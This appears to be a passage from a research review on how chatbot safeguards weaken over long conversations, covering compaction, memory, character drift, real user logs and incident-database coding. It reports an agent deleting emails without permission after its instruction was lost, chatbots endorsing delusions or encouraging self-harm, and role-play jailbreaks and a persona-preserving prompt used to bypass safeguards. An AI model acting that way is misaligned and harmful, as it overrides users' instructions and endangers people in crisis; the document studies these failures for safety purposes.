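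The same study found that replayed reasoning protected correct answers against bad advice, and most of this protection did not depend on the model having written the text. Consistency can therefore preserve refusals as well as concessions. A chatbot that has responded safely throughout should become harder to sway, and a decline should begin only after the first bad reply. Testers could check this by replacing the bad replies while keeping the user's messages unchanged. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this and found a small effect.

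Earlier concessions don't seem to fully explain why safeguards weaken. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had current models continue real conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbot use. With 350 more earlier messages from the same conversation, the models' rate of failing to discourage self-harm when the user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only conversations with enough earlier messages could be used in the longer test, so the two sets of conversations may differ somewhat. After the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had already shown the behaviour they were measuring, each extra 100 messages still made the models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm. The remaining effect could come from the conversation's length, the user's own messages or other kinds of concessions.

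Their results also cast doubt on reasoning as a general remedy. More reasoning made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions or behaved like a friend or partner. A model can check a running total by recalculating it from the original list, but it rarely has such a clear way to check its responses in a conversation about someone's beliefs.

### Drift away from the assistant character

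The helpful, cautious assistant that chatbot users talk to is one of many characters the underlying model can play. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere looked for this character inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's default behaviour. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it measures how closely the model is keeping to its default character.

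The researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, even though the users did not try to bypass any rules.

Models were more likely to give harmful answers when they were further from their default assistant role. When Lu and colleagues assigned models a role on the first turn and asked a harmful question on the second, the correlation between distance and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since the demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

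Drift does not necessarily build up as a conversation gets longer. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the change since its previous reply. Length may matter mainly because it gives a user time to move from asking about homework to expressing distress. If so, practical questions should also bring the default character back. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began by playing a broker of illegal financial information. It returned to its normal range after several ordinary how-to questions, then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

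Lu and colleagues also tested an intervention called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along that axis, and τ is the minimum. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise it changes nothing. The best settings applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers. They cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

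The researchers also replayed a conversation in which Llama had ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the model recognised serious distress and suggested contacting other people. This supports the view that character drift contributes to such failures, but it is a single case, and the study did not include any leading commercial models or models that reason before answering.

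### Warnings lost when a product shortens the conversation

Everything so far assumes that message 20 is still in the input, but in a longer conversation the product may have removed it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex compact long conversations. When a conversation passes a set length, the product sends all of it to a model with a fixed request for a summary, and later replies rely on that summary. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

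When a long conversation is compacted into a summary, the summary tends to keep what the model needs to finish the current task and can leave out earlier instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13, so the missing instruction does not explain all of them.

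Across a larger set of tests, compaction kept only 17% of such instructions on average, and it did worst on long chats covering many subjects. An instruction was more likely to survive if it came late in the conversation or if the user repeated it. A disclosure made once, at message 20 of 400, has neither advantage. But a summariser might give far more weight to suicidal intent than to a rule about emails. Wang and colleagues tested only instructions and preferences, so their 17% figure does not estimate how often disclosures survive.

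*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes the deletion of text during compaction from the gradual fading of text that is still present. Deletion should cause a sudden change when compaction occurs. A plain new statement of suicidal intent should still get a proper crisis response, because the chatbot doesn't need the history to understand it. The remedy for deletion is to store important information separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy the user's instructions into a list, which they attached to the summary. The list retained more than 90% of the instructions, and models complied in 93–96% of tests. OpenAI's safety summaries apply a similar idea to warning signs.

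### Memory that carries rapport but not risk

If message 400 is sent in a new session, the chatbot depends on the product's memory feature, which might supply the cat's name and the user's preferred tone but not her disclosure. Many systems retrieve only the memories that seem relevant to the latest message, and a question about a cat has little obvious connection to suicide.

Friendly context can also make a risky request look more legitimate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that safety risks with GPT-4o-mini rose steadily as the number of retrieved memories increased from one to ten. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which an assistant remembers its past reassurance and wrongly treats it as a reason to play down new symptoms.

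A chatbot can also remember a crisis and still fail to follow it up. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users based on chat histories donated by 22 people. Each simulation ran for 60 sessions, with a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety halfway through. The assistant, which had a memory, rarely gave plainly unproductive advice. But it often omitted follow-up and planning that clinicians expected, and it recommended next steps before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. The study compared these conversations with ones that contained no crisis, not with an assistant that had no memory, so it doesn't show that memory caused these faults.

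The cat question is a poor test of whether rapport weakens a safeguard, because a chatbot with no memory would also treat it as routine. A better test would be a plain statement of intent in a new session, tried with memory on and with memory off. If the crisis response is worse with memory on, the stored material is weakening the safeguard. If the response is equally good either way, the chatbot treats the cat question as routine because the disclosure is missing.

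### Classifiers that judge messages singly

A classifier that checks one message at a time would treat the cat question as harmless even at message 400. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, the user's messages came to look safer, so a filter that checked only those messages would have raised fewer alarms when they were most needed.

Salmani and Lewis recommend safeguards that add up risk across turns and respond more strongly when a harmful aim persists. For the user in the example, the disclosure would make the classifier more sensitive to later questions. The developer would have to decide how long to maintain this sensitivity, since a user who has recovered may not want questions about her cat to trigger crisis messages.

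### Tracing the question at message 400

| Cause | What happens at message 400 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Short safety training | The chatbot treats the question as routine, and might also mishandle a plain statement of intent | Train on long conversations with early disclosures |
| Fading influence | The disclosure is in the input but barely affects the reply | Repeat the disclosure or the safety instructions |
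| Consistency | The chatbot ignores the danger if it has already let other warning signs pass | Train the model to reverse its earlier mistakes |
| Character drift | A practical question pulls the chatbot back towards its default, but an emotional one might not | Cap activations |
| Compaction | The chatbot has no record of the disclosure | Keep warnings outside the summary |
| Selective memory | In a new session, the chatbot knows about the cat but not the disclosure | Retrieve warnings whatever the subject |
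| Single-message classifier | No alarm is triggered | Classify the whole conversation |

A tester with access to the system should first check whether the disclosure was in the model's input. If it was missing, compaction or memory is the likely cause. If it was present, the tester could rerun message 400 with the disclosure repeated, then with the earlier bad replies replaced, and see which change helps more. Repeating the disclosure in every case would be a good fix, but it wouldn't identify the cause because it could help with fading, compaction and memory.

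Several causes may act together. Compaction could remove the disclosure but keep the chatbot's concessions, so that consistency then works against the user.

### Which explanations have experimental support

Loss through compaction has the most direct support, because Wang and colleagues observed the same agent before and after compaction and then largely fixed the fault. The idea that summaries drop suicidal disclosures as readily as instructions is still conjecture. The explanation that models stay consistent with their earlier errors is also well supported. Researchers have changed models' later replies by editing the conversation history in tests with arithmetic and exam questions and, with a smaller effect, in simulated mental-health conversations.

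Capping provides strong evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its behavior. The evidence that longer conversations cause character drift is weak, because the measurements suggest that the subject of the latest message matters more than the length of the conversation. Early instructions clearly lost influence in older models, but fading attention is still only a hypothesis about why. Newer models can retain simple facts for a very long time.

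Safety training on short exchanges is a plausible root cause, but researchers have not isolated its effect in crisis conversations. A developer could do so by training two copies of a model on the same safety material, one in short exchanges and one in long ones. There is some evidence that more memories increase risk, but the idea that products preserve rapport while losing warnings is mostly conjecture. Classifiers that check one message at a time miss context by design, but it is unknown how often this has let a dangerous reply late in a conversation reach a user.

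## Studies of real users' conversation logs

Logs of real conversations can capture what simulations leave out, such as how a chatbot's reply one day affects what the user writes the next. But researchers don't control what real users write, so it is harder to tell why a reply went wrong.

### Whose conversations researchers have studied

The most detailed logs come from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat histories of 19 such people through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. They kept only English-language logs that showed signs of delusion. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One person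 exchanged 121,415 messages in 984 conversations over 583 days.

A language model labelled these messages using 28 categories, such as suicidal thoughts, romantic interest and a chatbot's claims to be sentient. Its labels matched the majority judgement of human raters on 78% of a test sample. For each label, the model was given only the message and the three before it, so it could recognise a declaration of love but could not detect that an ordinary question followed a disclosure of suicidal thoughts 300 messages earlier.

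Developers can study far more conversations in less depth. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations and those with malicious users. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. It also rated how vulnerable each user seemed and how much they relied on Claude. Privacy rules prevented the four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, from following users across conversations.

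*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tracked about 6,000 individual users over three months. Each had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. The study used classifiers to detect emotional signals such as seeking support or expressing affection.

The same team also ran a four-week trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits completed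 the trial.

Psychiatric records cover people a survey might never reach. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search allowed for misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients, PsyPost reported. Two researchers read the notes independently and judged that chatbot use may have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. The search missed patients whose chatbot use staff never recorded, so these figures don't give a rate of harm. The notes also describe the patients rather than the chatbot's replies, so they provide little evidence of whether a safeguard failed.

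### How chatbots replied to people in crisis

Two of the researchers who studied the 19 logs checked all 81 messages that the model had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

For 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper's chart shows the chatbot encouraging violence 33.3% of the time, but the text gives 17%. The 17% figure matches the chart's rate for *discouraging* violence, so it may be an error.

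These crisis responses were clearly unreliable, but the main results combine early and late replies, so they don't show whether the responses got worse as conversations went on. Splitting the 69 messages into early and late halves would be a weak test, because the share of replies that discouraged self-harm would have to fall by about 33 percentage points, say from 73% to 40%, for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

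The larger studies have enough conversations but didn't measure whether safeguards weakened as conversations went on. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, but they rated the user's state, not whether Claude gave a proper crisis response. In the four-week trial, classifiers found that the chatbot overlooked a user's distress and failed to suggest contacting someone in 4.17% of messages with the neutral voice and 3.27% with the more engaging one. These rates are averages over the whole month, so they don't show whether such failures became more common over time.

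In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined safeguards more directly. They audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot, to check how reliably it gave crisis resources to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Ash has a separate guardrail that supplements the model's own handling of risk. An audit like this could detect erosion if it compared similar disclosures of risk at different points in a conversation.

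### Longer conversations and worse replies

Moore and colleagues found that after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, they continued more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that safeguards in these areas may degrade over many turns.

Their calculation doesn't test this directly. It predicts how many messages remain while holding constant a message's relative position in the conversation. A message at the halfway point with 200 left must be in a conversation of 400, so the calculation in effect compares long conversations with short ones. It would give the same result if romantic messages were equally common at the start and end of long conversations but rare in short ones. That could happen because romance prolongs conversations, or because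 people who are already attached to a chatbot talk to it for longer.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, made better use of the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then estimated how much earlier endorsements predicted later ones. For the chatbot's replies, their model has roughly this form:

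log-odds of an endorsement = baseline + 5.68 × U + 1.25 × C

U is the sum of the user's earlier endorsements and C is the sum of the chatbot's own, with recent ones weighted most heavily. The baseline and the two multipliers vary from person to person, and the figures here are averages. A similar equation applies to the user's messages. The half-life is the number of messages the influenced person or chatbot sends before an endorsement loses half its influence.

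| Influence | Multiplier | Half-life | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on its own later replies | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's own earlier endorsements had the largest effect overall, roughly tripling the odds of another endorsement on average. A version of the model in which the chatbot did not influence the user fitted the logs much less well.

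An endorsement's influence halves about every two and a half replies, so only 6% is left after ten replies. One bad reply at turn 5 would have almost no direct effect at turn 400. The influence lasts because each new endorsement comes before the effect of the previous one has faded. This fits the idea that chatbots stay consistent with their earlier concessions, and it suggests that a run of safe replies could break the cycle.

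But Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical link over time doesn't prove cause. If a user spends an hour on one delusional theory, the chatbot's endorsements will cluster in that hour even if none of them causes the next. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided this problem in simulations by replacing a single bad reply, and found only a small effect. Mehta and colleagues' model also has no separate term for conversation length, so they can't tell whether the chatbot would have become more likely to endorse delusions as the conversation went on, even without its earlier endorsements.

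In the Claude data, most conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs escalated, with users adding new claims as Claude validated the old ones. A model inferred this from summaries of groups of similar conversations, not from a score at each turn. A summary that describes escalation could mean that Claude's standards slipped, or that Claude was equally agreeable throughout while the user's claims became more extreme.

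### When distress causes the long conversation

Participants in the four-week trial who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and socialising less, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, so the link may reflect reverse causation, with people talking for longer because they were having a bad month.

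Suppose 900 people in mild distress use a chatbot for half an hour a day, and 1% of them come to harm. Another 100, in severe distress, use it for three hours a day, and 10% of them come to harm. The heavy users would be ten times as likely to come to harm even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

Users' distress can also make a safeguard seem to weaken over long conversations when it hasn't. For example, a chatbot might mishandle 2% of vague hints about suicide and 20% of explicit plans, regardless of conversation length. If people in severe distress have longer conversations and are more explicit, long conversations will contain a higher share of bad replies. A correlation between length and harm therefore doesn't show that length weakened a safeguard. A study would need to show that the chatbot responds worse to comparable requests in longer conversations.

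Phang and colleagues used the trial to show that these relationships are hard to interpret. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT more, but the correlation was tiny, at −0.09. The correlation between use and the change in socialising over the month was stronger, at −0.217. Initial isolation therefore explains little of the link, but a setback during the month, such as a break-up, could have caused both heavier use and withdrawal. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so changes across all participants could reflect holidays or the season.

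Even in clinical cases, where a doctor is involved, the direction of causation is hard to establish. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with psychosis whose symptoms had improved little after six weeks of medication. He spent increasing amounts of time online, and eventually spent most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His illness began before the heavy use, but the chatbot may still have made it harder to treat.

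A third factor can also cause both the illness and the chatbot use. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had triggered the episode, though the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Mania can make people talk more and sleep less, which would lengthen their conversations whatever the chatbot wrote.

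### Comparing one person's early and late disclosures

A fairer test would compare replies to the same user early in one session and late in another. Suppose a user plainly states an intention to die at message 4 of a new session on Tuesday, and again at message 300 of another session on Thursday. The user's age, medical history and way of writing are the same both times, so they can't explain a worse reply on Thursday. The two disclosures should be close in date and equally explicit, and the same model version should have written both replies.

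Researchers could then pool many such pairs and count only those with one safe and one unsafe reply, since the others don't show a direction of change. If there were 80 of these and the safeguard was stable, the unsafe reply should come later in its session in about 40. If it came later in 60, that would be strong evidence that something about long sessions made the replies worse.

Some bias would remain, because a person may stay in a session for 300 messages on a night that is worse than the others. A user who receives a helpline number may also close the chat, so the sessions that reach message 300 could be ones in which the chatbot was already failing to direct the user to help. Replaying real logs with more or less of their history, as *DelusionEval* did, avoids some of these problems because the user's final message stays the same. But a longer history also contains more of the user's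 distress.

Privacy limits make the comparison within one person difficult for outsiders and awkward for developers:

- Sharma and colleagues couldn't link conversations by the same user, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.
- Phang and colleagues linked users' conversations over time but stored only the classifiers' labels, so a clinician couldn't check whether two disclosures were equally serious.
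- Mehta and colleagues plan to release their labels without the text or timestamps, which protects the 19 people but prevents others from matching disclosures by date.

Donated logs also have gaps. People may not share their whole history, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch wherever a user had edited a message or asked for a new reply. They left out hidden messages that give the chatbot instructions or context. Those messages can affect the reply, so an apparent change in behaviour could come from the omitted text.

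Developers could do much of this research without anyone reading private chats. A classifier could find pairs of similar disclosures and label the replies, and developers could publish only the totals. For a smaller group of users who consented, clinicians could read both messages in each pair to check that they were comparable. People who have died can't consent, and users in the worst distress may be the least able to, so the consenting group would probably be healthier than the people of most concern.

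### Reliance that builds across sessions

Some harm may build up even when no single reply should have triggered a safeguard. In the Claude data, some users asked what to text a partner, sent Claude's draft almost unchanged and came back for the next one, over dozens or hundreds of exchanges. Any one draft could be harmless, and these conversations were mostly stable, so a turn-by-turn measure of safety might not change even as the user made fewer and fewer decisions alone.

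The most reliant users asked questions as basic as whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support seemed to have collapsed. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether reliance on Claude had caused this or whether users relied on Claude because that support was already gone.

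Among heavy voice users in OpenAI's data with at least 14 days of use, emotional signals mostly stayed level or declined, and they increased for only a small minority. This gives some reason to doubt that reliance usually grows. Part of the decline may be a return to normal, since people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy use. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the increases came from the chatbot or from events in users' lives.

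The trial is also weak evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Adam Raine's family alleges that he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. A four-week trial of mostly light use could easily miss a form of dependence that takes months to develop.

Starting a new session doesn't always interrupt the build-up. One of the 19 people had the chatbot write a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into many new conversations and kept refining it. Limiting the chatbot's memory feature would not have stopped this pattern, because the user was in effect supplying the memory.

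Users' ratings are a poor warning of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Someone who still believes a delusion has no reason to complain. Ratings were lower than average, however, when users had sent messages or made decisions they regretted.

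*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a clinical commentary, lists other harms that can develop over days or weeks without an overtly unsafe reply, including lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. These harms may never appear in a chat log. To detect them, researchers would have to ask users about their lives at intervals, as in the four-week trial, and keep asking long enough to include people whose use grows from minutes to hours a day.

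## Whether existing failure categories can record gradual failures

A full chat log can show how a chatbot's replies changed over months. Coders for incident databases rarely have such a log, and they must fit each case into a fixed set of fields. The resulting record can omit the order of events in a gradual failure, even when the reports describe that order.

### What counts as one incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its editors follow the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which counts something as an incident if it is a "specific event or traceable episode" and an AI system meaningfully contributed to the alleged harm or near harm. A failure that builds up over months could therefore qualify as an episode,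 provided an editor can trace the individual occurrences.

Other definitions of an incident differ on whether it can be gradual. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs its own incident monitor, includes a "series of events" in its definition. AIAAIC, another public repository, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event", which fits slow erosion badly.

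AIID's editors decide whether an AI system was involved by asking if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. A chatbot that stops offering help can therefore be part of an incident without writing anything harmful. When a chatbot gives a false or offensive reply, editors also look for something more, such as reliance on the reply, repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury.

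AIID leaves out most erosion because it requires harm or near harm. Suppose a chatbot's refusals weaken by turn 300 and it starts to write a dangerous reply. If a classifier blocks the reply, the case usually doesn't count as near harm, because a built-in safeguard worked, but it may count if a parent walks in and takes the phone away. A bad reply that nobody acts on is normally a product error or an "issue", AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet caused harm. AIID can therefore record erosion that came before harm or near harm, but not how often safeguards erode.

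AIID also groups incidents as variants if they involve the same system and have similar causes and harms. Its page for Adam Raine's death, Incident 1192, lists Zane Shamblin's death as a similar incident. The two cases involved the same system and the same harm, but they would not be variants if a safeguard eroded in one and an upgrade broke it in the other, because the causes would differ. An editor needs to know the failure mechanism to apply the rule properly, and AIID's standard form has no field for it.

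### How the main schemes classify Incident 1192

The standard record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the systems involved and the date. The failure itself goes into a description of about 500 characters. For Incident 1192, AIID reports that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine empathetic support but also allegedly provided details of suicide methods, validated his attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family. A reader can't tell from the description whether the support came first. The editor's note has a timeline, but it covers events in his life and the lawsuit, not changes in the chatbot's replies.

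AIID also hosts several taxonomies, sets of categories that outside groups or its own staff apply to the incidents. As of July 2026, the page for Incident 1192 showed only the taxonomy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One part of it sorts incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains of risk, and the other records who or what caused the harm, whether it was intended and when it arose.

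A program, not an editor, chose the categories for Incident 1192. It picked the subdomain "Overreliance and unsafe use", named the AI as the main cause, and marked the harm as unintentional and post-deployment. None of these entries records that a safeguard worked and later failed. The timing entry refers to the stage in the system's life, so a user's first message to ChatGPT and their ten-thousandth are both post-deployment. The subdomain also fits poorly with the named cause, since "unsafe use" suggests that the user, rather than the AI, caused the harm. MIT's seventh domain, for AI system safety, failures and limitations, would arguably suit an eroded safeguard better.

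Two other AIID taxonomies could add detail, but they cover only some of the incidents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 were classified under one taxonomy and 188 under the other. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no taxonomy covers the full database.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) comes closest to recording mechanisms. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. Annotators record what a system was for, how it worked and which technical causes made it fail. They link each entry to a passage in a report and mark it "known" or "potential". For the first 41 incidents, they listed an average of 3.78 causes per incident and marked just over half of all their entries "potential".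 Annotators can add new causes to the list, so they could record safeguard erosion as a cause of Incident 1192.

A list of causes doesn't show the order in which they occurred. Paeth and colleagues found that the GMF is harder to apply to long incidents because the developer may change the model or add protections during them. In the Raine case, both the model's written rules and ChatGPT's memory of the user could have changed over the seven months.

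The other taxonomy, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, classifies harm. Tangible harm involves observable injury, loss or damage, and intangible harm usually can't be observed directly. Adam Raine's death is a tangible harm that occurred. Any growing dependence on the chatbot beforehand would be intangible, and Paeth and colleagues note that coders often can't establish whether such harm happened. CSET tells users in *Adding structure to AI Harm* to adapt the framework to their own questions, so a coder could add a field for erosion. CSET examined how harms come about in a separate report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

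The OECD's monitor collects news articles automatically. The structured fields in its entry *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* list death and psychological harm, children as the affected group, and chatbots and content generation as the system's tasks. Each of the entry's more than 30 articles has an AI-written note explaining why the event counts as an incident. One note attributes the death to a "failure to maintain safety in extended conversations". Others attribute it to a failure to intervene, "malfunction or misuse", or simply the use of ChatGPT. The database therefore records the idea of erosion, but only in free text, where it won't show up in any count. That note also presents as fact a causal link that OpenAI disputes.

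A second record, the OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths*, combines Stein-Erik Soelberg's case with the suicide of a teenager, apparently Adam Raine. A single entry for the failure mechanism could not describe both cases.

Researchers who build their own datasets simplify in similar ways. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) includes a "failure mechanism" for each case, which for Adam Raine's death gives the alleged harmful outputs, with no indication that any earlier reply was safe. For *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), GPT-5 reduced each of 18 real cases to one chatbot action and one outcome. In one example, the outcome traces a user's progression from anxiety to psychosis, but the action is a single fixed pattern of chatbot behaviour.

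### The case for coding only the harmful reply

Most deaths linked to chatbots that are recorded in incident databases involve at least one reply that looks bad on its own. In the Raine case, the family quotes several such replies. A coder can compare each reply with the developer's rules and record a harmful output without deciding what happened over the previous six months. Recording erosion requires much more inference, often from excerpts that one side's lawyers selected.

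A simple category is also enough for some purposes. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots were becoming safer for US users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million out of 4 million in 2024 to 4 million out of 12 million in 2025, while the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. The harmful counts are probably much too high, because the researchers applied failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests to all such conversations. But they could estimate the trend without knowing at which turn each chatbot failed.

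The strongest practical objection to new categories is that coders already disagree about how to apply the existing ones. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children. Two team members coded the incidents independently, and the researchers checked their agreement on a sample of 150. Agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By convention, firm conclusions need a score above 0.80.

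Coders agreed least where the boundaries between categories were in dispute, such as between improper and malicious use. They would probably agree even less on whether a safeguard eroded or never covered the case, since they usually need the transcript to tell the two apart. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between CSET's coders but didn't remove it.

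Adding categories doesn't always reduce agreement between raters, though. In the study by Sterna and colleagues, raters agreed far more after two precise categories replaced a vague one, and an erosion category would need to be just as precise.

### What a code for one reply leaves out

A code for single replies cannot record a failure in which every reply looks acceptable alone. Jiao and colleagues discuss this problem in the case of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old Character.AI user, writing that "no single turn need cross a safety threshold" for the interaction as a whole to end in harm. They coded the failure as overreliance or misleading human-like design. They also noted that the app did not direct him to crisis help, but their scheme counts only one failure mode per incident, so their totals omit this second failure.

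A related problem is that a coder may not recognise an omission, even though AIID's rules and the count by Mengesha and colleagues both allow for a chatbot that fails to act. If a user says she intends to die and the reply contains no helpline, the fault is visible in that exchange. If she asks about rehoming her cat 380 messages after saying this, the missing offer of help is a fault only because of what she disclosed earlier. A coder who saw only the last exchange would see nothing unusual in the question or the answer.

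The best reason to record erosion separately is that it needs a different repair. If a chatbot never recognised a certain kind of risk, the developer has to teach it to. If it recognised the risk at turn 5 and missed it at turn 500, more training on single messages may achieve nothing, because the chatbot would already pass single-message tests. The developer would need to train and test it on long conversations or add a monitor that follows the whole session. If both failures are filed under "harmful output", the developer can't tell from the category which repair is needed.

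The study of child incidents shows how easily incident codes can obscure the right remedy. Jiao and colleagues call for safety tests that cover whole sessions, but they base this on a close reading of the Setzer case rather than on its code. Their corresponding policy priority, which rests partly on a count of 146 incidents coded as overreliance or misleading design, is to turn off features such as intimate roleplay by default for minors. That may well be a good idea, but it wouldn't stop a safeguard from weakening in an ordinary homework chatbot.

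Single-reply codes are therefore good enough for counting harms but are a poor basis for deciding what to fix. In Incident 1192, they would be accurate but incomplete.

### Four ways to record erosion

Applied to Incident 1192, four possible remedies would change the record as follows:

| Remedy | Change to the record |
|---|---|
| A new failure category | "Safeguard erosion", either added to the existing label or replacing it |
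| A field for erosion with the values yes, no and unknown | The existing label stays, and the new field reads "unknown" |
| A coded sequence of events | About eight entries in order, each giving the safeguard, whether it worked, and the source |
| Separate records for each episode | One record for each alleged suicide attempt and one for the death |

A new category for erosion would work well in the GMF, which allows several causes per incident and lets coders mark each as "potential", but it would cause problems in a scheme that allows only one failure mode. If a coder moved the Setzer case from overreliance to erosion, the overreliance total would fall although nothing about the case had changed. Sidhu and colleagues warn that continually revising categories makes incidents hard to compare over time. Under a taxonomy policy on a test version of AIID's website, new taxonomies should also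 not substantially duplicate existing ones, and coders should be able to apply the categories clearly. Erosion is distinct enough to avoid duplication, but coders could apply it clearly only with a strict rule about evidence.

If an incident lacks the category's label, a researcher also can't tell whether the coder ruled out erosion or never considered it.

A yes/no/unknown field solves that problem and leaves the older labels unchanged, so existing trends remain comparable. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer because forcing coders to choose yes or no can produce many false entries. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 chatbot incidents involved erosion, and coders forced to choose were right 90% of the time. They would correctly mark 45 incidents "yes" and wrongly mark 95 others "yes", so about two-thirds of the "yes" entries would be false.

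AIID discourages "Unknown" as a routine tag for people and organisations because it gives researchers no information and distorts counts. For erosion, however, "Unknown" is informative because it means someone checked the evidence and found it insufficient. The field's main limitation is that it doesn't record which safeguard weakened or when, so it can't show that a chatbot stopped suggesting outside help but still refused to describe methods.

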